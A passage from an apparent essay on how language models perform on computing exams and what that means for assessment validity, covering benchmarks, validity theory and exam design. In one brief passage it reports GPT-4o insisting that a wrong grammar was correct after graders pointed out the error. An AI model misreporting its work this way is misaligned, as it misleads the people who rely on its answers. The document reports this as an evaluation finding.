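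The comparison is biased against the programs because lecturers gave written answers about three quarters of the marks for a sound method with a wrong number, while programs with a wrong result got no marks. Counting only the final number, the programs were right in 428 of 690 runs (62%), and the written answers could have reached at most 42%. The two figures come from different runs, but a gap of 20 points is a substantial improvement.

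Running code should also help with questions that require carrying out an algorithm. ChatGPT-3.5 could write standard algorithms, and running them avoids mistakes in tracking visited nodes or hash table slots. The student still has to give the program the right input, which is harder when the network is given as a drawing.

### Larger models

When Bordt and von Luxburg reran the Tübingen exam with GPT-4, it scored 24 out of 40 points, almost the same as the student average of 23.9. This was 3.5 points more than ChatGPT-3.5, but only one of those points came from exercises 4 to 7, where ChatGPT-3.5 had done worst. GPT-4 still scored zero on two of those exercises. The other 2.5 points came from exercises that ChatGPT-3.5 could already partly do, such as multiple choice.

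In *Investigating the Capabilities of Generative AI in Solving Data Structures*, Li, Broner and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Irvine, tested later versions on free-response homework and exam questions. Two graders per topic rated each result from 1 to 5 and kept the lower rating when they disagreed. A 5 meant that the model consistently solved the problem unaided, and a 4 meant that it did so after someone pointed out a mistake obvious even to a naive student. The researchers counted problems with either rating as "trivially solvable".

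GPT-4 reached that standard on 48 of 62 problems in data structures and algorithms (77%). It did so on seven of nine dynamic programming problems, which students find hard, but only two of five on binary trees, which they find easier. When asked to draw the tree that matches two given traversals, it explained the method correctly but drew the wrong tree. Hints did not help, even when the graders told it which node was at the top. ChatGPT-3.5 had also described a sound method but got the example wrong.

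The researchers used GPT-4o for an upper-division course on the theory of computation, where it reached the standard on 47 of 103 problems (46%).

| Topic | Trivially solvable |
|---|---|
| Proofs about context-free languages | 12 of 15 |
| Computational complexity | 19 of 26 |
| Proofs about regular languages | 4 of 6 |
| Decidability | 6 of 10 |
| Regular languages | 5 of 10 |
| Context-free languages | 1 of 28 |
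| Turing machines | 0 of 8 |

The two lowest rows include designing a grammar or a simple abstract machine for a given set of strings. One question asked for a grammar that generates strings of a's, then b's, then c's, in which the number of b's equals the number of a's or the number of c's. A grammar is a set of replacement rules. GPT-4o correctly split the task into two cases and solved the case where the b's match the c's. For the other case, it wrote

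S → AB, A → aAb or nothing, B → bBc or nothing

The rule for A correctly produces equal numbers of a's and b's. B should then add any number of c's, using the rule B → cB | ε. GPT-4o's version adds a b with every c, so it generates "abbc", which breaks the condition, and cannot generate "abcc", which meets it. When the graders pointed out the mistake, GPT-4o's replies either broke other parts of the grammar or still described the answer as correct.

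GPT-4o and GPT-4 answered different questions, so these results do not show that GPT-4o was weaker. GPT-4o also received whole question papers as PDF files with a request for brief answers, which left it little room to show its working. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* reports that, on exams from Tel Aviv University, GPT-4o scored 56.7% on multiple-choice questions and 46.7% on closed-ended questions, while Claude 3.5 scored 61.5% and 49.3%. Larger models made fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-3.5, but many of their mistakes were of the same kind.

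### Reasoning models

OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in September 2024, according to the survey *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Both o1 and later reasoning models start as ordinary language models. Developers then train them on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several long attempts at each question, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write attempts like those that reached a right answer.

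A common version of this training scores each attempt relative to the others at the same question:

A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the model shifts towards whatever the right attempts had in common. If all eight attempts are right, or all wrong, the question teaches the model nothing.

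Unlike the human rankings used to train ChatGPT-3.5, this method rewards only a correct result, so a fluent explanation that ends in a wrong number gets no reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how a model learned to check its steps, go back and try a different approach when an attempt failed. The model used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. The Yale scripts had limited a model related to ChatGPT-3.5 to 256 tokens.

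Checking matters most in long calculations. If a model gets 95% of steps right and then fixes four out of five of its errors, its accuracy per step rises to 99%, and its chance of getting ten steps in a row right rises from about 60% to about 90%.

### Exam results from 2025 and 2026

The best recent test of models on computing exams is *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026). The study used 433 four-option questions from the 2024 and 2025 national exams, 247 in computer engineering and the rest in electrical engineering. It tested four models in October 2025, with reasoning switched on, in both Persian and English. Unlike most of the 2023 studies, it kept the questions with figures and gave the models the images.

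The published counts make it possible to separate text and figure questions within computer engineering.

| Model | Text only (189 questions) | With a figure (58 questions) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 65.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.2% | 67.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% | 54.3% | 76.9% |
| Grok 4 | 82.5% | 50.9% | 75.1% |

The four models' scores on text questions are too close to rank them. After correction for guessing, GPT-5 scored about 78% on text questions and 54% on those with figures, while Grok 4 scored about 77% and 35%. Questions with figures may also be harder in other ways, which could explain part of the gap between text and figure scores.

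Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad used the models through Perplexity, a web service, and did not switch off its web search, so a model could have looked up some answers. The language made little difference to the totals, but each model answered between 14% and 20% of the questions correctly in only one of the two languages, split roughly evenly between them. A single run could therefore still be misleading about any particular question.

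Current chatbots have less trouble with programming exams. *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (2026) compares several of them on a university test covering data structures and error handling. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot scored higher than they had a year earlier. Most of the faults it describes were small, such as unused methods and redundant lines, but Claude left out an import statement, which tells Java where to find a library, so its program did not compile. All the chatbots sorted a list with a technique outside the core course materials.

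### Which failures no longer hold

The best models of late 2026 do exam-sized arithmetic correctly and can carry out a standard procedure on a small example without losing track of the steps. ChatGPT-3.5's failures at these tasks are therefore no longer evidence of what language models can do.

The clearest evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 questions that are easy for people. Its mathematical and algorithmic questions involve simple sums, sorting, rearranging text and applying rules to symbols. Like ChatGPT-3.5, the models had no calculator and could not run code. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on these questions, where a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly every time.

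Later models can also write sound proofs. Kelly and colleagues list recent advances that include AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and Alpöge's formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also mention a gold-medal performance by AI at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams.

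Newer models are also no longer limited to text, and they read diagrams better than their predecessors. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports a significant improvement on complex diagrams in undergraduate physics.

Progress is less certain on questions that depend on an obscure fact. Longer reasoning cannot supply a detail the model never learned, and models from 2025 did little better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on questions about one manufacturer's security products.

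### What still goes wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* has 136 groups of four questions. Each group contains an original and three close variants, which change the names or the layout but keep the same logic. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions so that at least one of several earlier models would fail them. They kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved the original.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right. But the top five models averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each.

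The researchers estimated this stricter score from six answers to each question. If *c* of the six are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four from *c*. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the group's score. Suppose a model gets three questions right six times out of six and the fourth five times out of six. Its accuracy is 23/24, or 96%, but its score for the group is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%.

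The top five averaged 96.9% accuracy. If their errors were spread evenly and independently, that would give 0.969¹⁶, or about 60%. The actual figure is 85.8%, which is much higher because the errors cluster on a few questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

Most of the remaining errors involve images, with mistakes in visual perception accounting for 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Reading a network or tree diagram in an exam paper requires these skills, and one misread arrow can make an otherwise correct trace wrong.

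More reasoning does little to fix misread images. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. This is probably because the model reasons from its first reading of the image, so extra steps build on the same mistake. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a harder test of visual perception, included 461 items out of 2,876 (16%) that none of eight models solved in three runs. That count was made before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra.

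Two of ChatGPT-3.5's other errors persist in later models in a milder form. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or accepted a false premise. ChatGPT-3.5 did much the same in Tübingen when it gave quicksort's textbook running time for a program that had overwritten the list. Kelly and colleagues also found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure, 111 of them from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result but wrote down a different one.

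## What the results mean for the validity of assessment

A student who scored 20.5 points on the Tübingen exam, as ChatGPT-3.5 did, would have passed, and the university would have concluded that the student knew the basics of algorithms. Validity is how well evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a test score. The question here is whether the same score supports the same conclusion about a chatbot, or about a student who copied from one.

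The psychologist Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what a score means, not of the test itself. An exam can therefore support a sound conclusion about second-year students without supporting one about a language model.

Messick described two ways a test score can mislead. The test may leave out important parts of the ability it should measure, which he called construct underrepresentation. It may also measure something irrelevant to that ability, which can make it unfairly hard or easy. For example, a knowledge test that demands advanced reading skills is unfairly hard for poor readers, and a sight-reading test is unfairly easy for a musician who already knows the piece.

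### What a pass shows about the model

When a student answers an exam question correctly, teachers assume that the student has not memorized a huge collection of similar questions and could also answer a slightly different one. Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, argues that neither assumption is safe for AI systems. A Wharton business professor had given ChatGPT an A+ on a question from his final exam, but when Mitchell tested the same concept with a differently worded question, ChatGPT's answer was incoherent. That is only one question, but the Spanish procedure with the misleading name also supports her argument.

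Mitchell also warns that a system can be right for the wrong reason. One program classified skin tumours successfully partly because it detected rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant tumours. Something similar could happen in an exam. ChatGPT's textbook answer to the altered quicksort question would have earned full marks on an ordinary one, and the examiner would not have found out that ChatGPT could ignore part of a program.

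Bordt and von Luxburg suspected that ChatGPT had the kind of advantage Messick describes, like a musician asked to sight-read a piece they already know. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (AI Snake Oil, 2023), add that a model trained on many similar questions can answer a new one with much shallower reasoning than a person needs. They also object to using exam results to predict performance at work, because a lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions.

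Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turned this objection into a formal argument. Call a person's understanding of a concept *f*, a rule that labels every possible example right or wrong, and call the correct rule f\*. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. A good exam uses a small set of questions *S*, a "keystone", such that for every rule *f* that a person might hold,

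if f(x) = f\*(x) for every question x in S, then f = f\*

If students confuse postorder only with preorder or inorder (left side, node, right side), a single question about a three-node tree is enough to show which rule a student follows. A tree with 2 at the top, 1 on the left and 3 on the right gives 1, 3, 2 in postorder; 2, 1, 3 in preorder; and 1, 2, 3 in inorder. But that question would not be enough to test a model, which might get every three-node tree right and still omit a number from a larger one, as ChatGPT omitted 20.

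Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked for an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misjudged whether an example fitted the concept about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

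A correct definition is weak evidence of understanding, even from a person, because students memorize definitions too. Computing exams therefore also ask them to apply the concepts. The Tübingen exam did so, but ChatGPT's total of 20.5 points doesn't show its trouble with running algorithms because it combines the marks for tracing algorithms with those for writing pseudocode.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how researchers could check whether a test measures the same thing in people and in models. In a standard model of testing, a candidate's score on question *i* is

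X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the candidate's ability, α_i reflects how easy the question is, λ_i is how strongly the score depends on the ability, and ε_i is noise. The test is "measurement invariant" if candidates of equal ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. For people and models, this requires α_i and λ_i to be the same in both groups.

ChatGPT and the students did well on such different exercises that the same total probably did not reflect the same ability. In an invented example, students of ability ξ, where 0 is average, score an average of 2.5 + 0.5ξ points out of four on tracing an algorithm and 1.5 + ξ on dynamic programming. Ignoring noise, a student with full marks in dynamic programming has an ability of 2.5 and should get 3.75 points on the trace. In Tübingen, ChatGPT earned four points on dynamic programming and zero on the exercise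 that included the hash table. A single exam script proves little on its own, because students also have odd gaps in their knowledge.

There is also a good case for accepting a model's right answers as evidence of competence. Examiners cannot directly observe a student's understanding either, and they accept right answers to varied, unfamiliar questions as evidence of it. Anyone who rejects the same evidence from a model needs a reason that applies to models and not to people. Even ChatGPT-3.5 provided some evidence of this kind. It used a sound method in 70 of 85 parts of the Madrid exercises, which the lecturers had not put online.

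Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) take this much further in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* and answer yes. They regard theories that "retreat before each new success" as dogma. Marcus replies in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on individual tasks, many of them well known, is not enough to show general intelligence. But interpreting an exam on algorithms does not require settling what general intelligence is.

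Sensitivity to wording is a much weaker objection to a current model's exam pass than it was to ChatGPT-3.5's. A reader of the post by Narayanan and Kapoor gave Mitchell's reworded question to GPT-4, which answered correctly every time. The best models of late 2026 also answer most altered questions consistently. Inferring how a model would perform at work from its exam results remains doubtful, because better exam answers do not by themselves show how it handles a large, unfamiliar program.

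ChatGPT-3.5's pass is evidence that it should score about the same on another set of questions of the same kind, an inference of a kind that Mancoridis and colleagues also accept. The pass isn't evidence that ChatGPT could do what a student with the same mark could do.

Tests designed for models often have similar problems. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 38.2% of the benchmarks, at least some of the questions came from human exams or other existing material.

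Reusing exams can distort a model's score. Bean and colleagues note that examiners who ban calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on such an exam does not predict how it handles larger numbers. The determinant that ChatGPT got wrong is exactly 10, which suggests that someone chose the entries for hand calculation. If many of the numerical questions in that collection were like this, the 39.5% accuracy may even overstate how well ChatGPT-3.5 calculated.

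### What an unsupervised mark shows about the student

When a university awards credit for a take-home assignment, it concludes that the answer deserves its mark, and that the student would do about as well on similar questions and could use the skill outside the course. It then concludes that the student should move on to the next course or receive a degree. *When Students Use AI* divides such a chain of conclusions into six links and lists ten threats to its validity.

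A correct program deserves full marks whoever wrote it, so copying from a chatbot does not make the mark wrong. However, the mark no longer shows how the student would do on similar questions without the chatbot, which undermines every further conclusion drawn from it. More careful marking cannot fix this. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* cites a University of Reading study in which 94% of AI-generated submissions went undetected and earned grades about half a classification above the average student's.

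How much a pass proves depends on how often students who can't do the work pass anyway. Suppose that 60% of a class can do the work and that 95% of these students pass. If the others pass with probability *q*, the share of passing students who can do the work is

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4q)

In this invented class, students who can't do the work pass 20% of the time on their own and 90% of the time with a chatbot.

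| Students who can't do the work | Their pass rate | Share of passing students who can do the work |
|---|---|---|
| None use the chatbot | 20% | 88% |
| Half use it | 55% | 72% |
| All use it | 90% | 61% |

In the last row, a pass adds almost no evidence that a student can do the work, because the teacher already knew that 60% of the class could.

According to the same Times Higher Education article, 88% of undergraduates in a 2025 survey had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53% in 2024. These figures include harmless uses, such as asking for an explanation, so they do not show how many students submitted work they could not have done themselves.

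The second link was never completely secure. *The Essay and Multiple-choice Questionnaires Are Not Dead, But No Longer Enough* (Crawford, Fitzgerald and Taylor, 2026) argues that AI exposed existing limits of judging learning from submitted work. Students could always copy from a friend or pay someone to do the work. But *ChatGPT in computing education* (Shardlow and Latham, 2023) points out that a friend knows about the cheating and may reveal it, while a student can use a chatbot without anyone else knowing.

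*Can Students without Prior Knowledge Use ChatGPT to Answer Test Questions?* (Shoufan, 2023) tested the second link directly. In several experiments, 41 to 56 computer engineering students used ChatGPT to answer old test questions before they had learned the topics. Shoufan compared their scores with those of 24 to 61 students from earlier terms, who had answered the same questions in a quiz or exam. Overall, the ChatGPT group scored slightly lower, with an effect size of −0.16.

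An effect size is usually the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores. If the standard deviation was 15 marks, an effect size of −0.16 would be a difference of 2.4 marks. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average student with ChatGPT would still have scored higher than about 44% of those who had taken the course.

Effect sizes varied very widely around the overall figure, from −2.55, where the average ChatGPT user would have beaten fewer than 1% of the comparison group, to 1.23, where they would have beaten about 89%. The students with ChatGPT did best on conceptual questions and code analysis, and worst on code completion and questions with images. The result on completion is surprising, because a GPT-3.5 model did very well on completion questions in the tests by Savelka and colleagues. The questions probably differed, and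 students who don't know a topic may also struggle to give ChatGPT the right context or fit its code into a template.

Shoufan concludes that students without enough background should not rely on ChatGPT. That is sensible advice for students who want a good mark, but the result is more worrying for teachers. Students who had not learned the material scored almost as well as those who had, and a test that hardly separates the two groups can't show who has learned it. The small difference is only a rough estimate, because the groups came from different terms and worked under different conditions.

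### Exams that permitted ChatGPT

Even when students are allowed to use a chatbot, their marks may still depend on it. Wazan, Taj and colleagues (2023), in *How to Design and Deliver Courses for Higher Education in the AI Era*, examined this in security courses at Zayed University in the United Arab Emirates and the University of Toulouse in France. The exams were open-book, with essay or short-answer questions that drew on class discussions and the lecturer's research. Students could choose whether to use ChatGPT, and those who did had to submit their conversations with it.

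The analysis covered 610 answers by 71 students in five exams. After marking them, the lecturer rated how much each student had used ChatGPT for each answer, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (asked it several questions). The students did not use it for 44% of the answers, only pasted in the exam question for about 16%, and asked it several questions for 35%.

Wazan and colleagues' results are less clear than their abstract, which reports no correlation between grades and ChatGPT use. Across answers, greater use had a small but statistically significant correlation with higher marks (0.13, p < 0.01), accounting for less than 2% of the variation in marks. The p-value may be too low, because each student contributed several answers and these are not independent. Across students, the correlation was almost the same (0.14) but not significant (p = 0.24).

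With 71 students, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between ChatGPT use and grades runs from about −0.10 to 0.36, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a moderate one. The students also chose when to use ChatGPT. If weaker students used it more often, it could have raised their marks considerably even though its use showed little correlation with grades. A fair test would randomly assign students to exams with or without ChatGPT.

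In the study, access to ChatGPT alone did not guarantee a good answer. Some students misinterpreted a good answer from ChatGPT and submitted a wrong one. Others could not describe an image in the question well enough to get help. An exam that permits AI can test the knowledge these students lacked, but only if the model does not give a complete answer on the first attempt.

### Setting questions that a model gets wrong

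In 2023, Joshi and colleagues suggested that precise, objective questions might test students better than subjective ones in take-home work. ChatGPT had explained things well but often got the specific answer wrong, and it had done worst on numerical questions. The researchers expected ChatGPT to improve and planned to test their recommendations in controlled experiments.

The advice offered little protection even then. With half marks for partly correct answers, ChatGPT's numerical score would have been 52%, a pass at many universities. Students could also ask ChatGPT for a program and run it, which removed the arithmetic errors in Madrid.

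Better models then removed most of the remaining weaknesses. RTÉ's *'The results astonished me'*, published in February 2025, is an engineering lecturer's account of testing chatbots on his 2024 exam in electrical power engineering at University College Cork. GPT-4o mini, then the most widely used free version of ChatGPT, scored 90%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 94%. The 61 students who took the exam averaged 63.8%. The lecturer marked the chatbots' answers himself, knowing where they came from, but that can hardly explain a lead of more than 26 points. Both models still made strange errors on some Master's-level exam papers.

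The underlying problem is that the advice relied on a weakness of one model, while students still needed to learn the material. Keeping only the questions that a particular model gets wrong also changes what the exam measures, even if the full question bank reflects the course well.

| Type of question | In the bank | Model gets wrong | Share of the new exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 40 | 4 | 17% |
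| Writing code | 30 | 3 | 13% |
| Tracing code | 20 | 10 | 43% |
| Calculation | 10 | 6 | 26% |

Ana gets 80% on explaining and writing code but 40% on tracing and calculation, and Ben does the reverse. On an exam that represents the whole bank, Ana scores 68% and Ben 52%. On the new exam their scores swap, because it mostly tests two skills that made up less than a third of the course. The teacher has deliberately introduced what Messick calls construct underrepresentation.

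An exam built around questions that one model gets wrong would have to change with every release, because the next model will get different questions wrong. By late 2026, the best models' remaining errors on easy questions mostly involved images. A teacher who chose questions to defeat these models would now fill the exam with diagrams that are hard to read, which would disadvantage students with poor eyesight and measure little about computing.

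One exercise by Wazan and colleagues shows how quickly such a question can fail. The lecturer encrypted a question about firewalls with a shift cipher, using the number of students at the last class as the shift, and gave half the marks for decrypting it. ChatGPT tried several shifts, and with a shift of 3 it produced "Expialm why calmulatig GCP state", which a student could repair to "Explain why calculating TCP state". The paper also prints a correct cipher program that ChatGPT had written, and a student could make such a program try all 25 shifts with a small change. A student who understood firewalls but could not decrypt the question would lose all the marks.

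Shardlow and Latham's paper came out of a July 2023 workshop with 65 academics from 33 British universities. It suggests teaching in a purpose-built programming language with few examples online. A model's training data would then help it less, but students would spend time on a language that no employer uses. The paper also suggests setting larger projects that use purpose-built software interfaces, which is closer to real programming work. Neither approach makes marks for unsupervised work secure, because a student can give the model the documentation.

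### Supervising the work, or allowing AI

Universities can control who or what does the work, rather than looking for a model's weak points. They can do this in several ways, which have different drawbacks.

| Assessment | What a good mark supports | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Invigilated written exam | The student can answer such questions alone and under time pressure | Stress, little room for large projects, difficult for distance learners |
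| Oral exam | The student can explain and defend an answer | Examiners' time, few questions per student, uneven questioning |
| Supervised coding | The student can write and test a small program | Computer rooms, several sittings, fewer tools than at work |
| Assessment that permits AI | The student can produce the work with the tools allowed | Unequal access to tools, conversation logs to read, a less clear share for the student |

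The Cork lecturer considers supervised, in-person assessment the only way to guarantee that a graduate knows something about the subject. He acknowledges the common criticism that formal exams can reward exam technique. In computing, coverage may be the larger problem, because nobody can design, build and test a substantial piece of software in three hours. A degree that relies only on written exams would therefore leave out much of what programmers do.

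Shardlow and Latham consider face-to-face oral assessment robust, with a low risk of cheating with AI. The protection comes from having the student in the room and has little to do with the difficulty of the questions, since ChatGPT-3.5 did very well in the simulated orals at Krefeld. It is weaker in a video call if the student can read answers from a screen.

Oral exams take less extra time than one might expect. Examining 200 students for 20 minutes each takes one examiner about 67 hours, or 133 hours in total if two examiners are present. In Tübingen, ten assistants marked about 200 written exams in a day, a total of 80 hours if each worked for eight. However, 20 minutes leave time for only a few questions. For a student who can answer 60% of the questions in a course, the standard error of the score is 22 percentage points with five independent questions and 8 points with 40. Examiners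 can learn more from follow-up questions than from five multiple-choice answers, but they may also ask some students harder questions than others.

Programming assessments need more protection than most, because even ChatGPT-3.5 solved nearly all the beginners' exercises that researchers gave it. Shardlow and Latham suggest that students write code on paper or on offline computers. On paper, students can't run their code, so they may lose marks for a missing bracket that a compiler would have reported. Offline computers avoid this problem, but a department with 50 of them needs four sittings for 200 students, and probably four versions of the exam.

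Permitting AI brings the exam closer to professional work, but leaves less room to tell students apart. If a model alone scores *m* marks out of 100 and a student using it scores *s*, the student has earned this share of the marks that the model left over:

(s − m) / (100 − m)

This has the same form as chance-corrected accuracy, with the model in place of the random guesser. GPT-4o mini alone would score 90 on the Cork exam, leaving ten marks for a student to gain. A student who submitted a script worth 92 would have gained two of those ten marks, or 20%, but two markers could easily disagree by two marks. Assessments that permit AI therefore need tasks on which the model alone does badly, and these become harder to find with each new model.

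Teachers can mark how a student reached an answer as well as the answer itself. Wazan and colleagues built an exam system to run inside a locked-down browser and record what each student asked the chatbot and did with its answers. These records are better evidence of the student's contribution than the final answer, but someone has to read them, and a student who asked many questions did not necessarily understand more.

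Several universities have tried to keep unsupervised work and regulate the use of AI in it. Stuff (2025) describes a traffic-light system in which an "amber" essay may allow AI for ideas but not for writing, and a "green" one allows any use. The University of Melbourne requires students to declare how they used AI. The article argues that clear rules are not enough to keep an assessment valid. Teachers usually have no way to check a declaration, so the rules mainly restrict the students who follow them.

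The University of Sydney separates the two purposes in its two-lane model. According to Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World*, the first lane uses supervised exams, presentations or demonstrations to assess knowledge and skills that students must have themselves. In the second lane, students use AI openly, and the assessment should make their own contribution measurable. Northeastern University reports that Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, has adopted the model.

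The two-lane model usefully specifies which conclusion each mark should support. Phillip Dawson, an assessment researcher at Deakin University, told a conference that "validity matters more than cheating", as reported in Times Higher Education's *AI* (2025). An exam without cheating can still measure the wrong thing, and bringing back every old written exam would not solve that problem.

Averaging the marks removes the separation between supervised and unsupervised work. With equal weights, a student who gets 90% for a take-home project and 20% in the supervised exam averages 55% and passes, although the exam result suggests that the student has learned very little. Requiring a pass in the supervised part prevents this, but a student who did the project honestly could then fail because of one bad exam, so the university would need to offer a resit.
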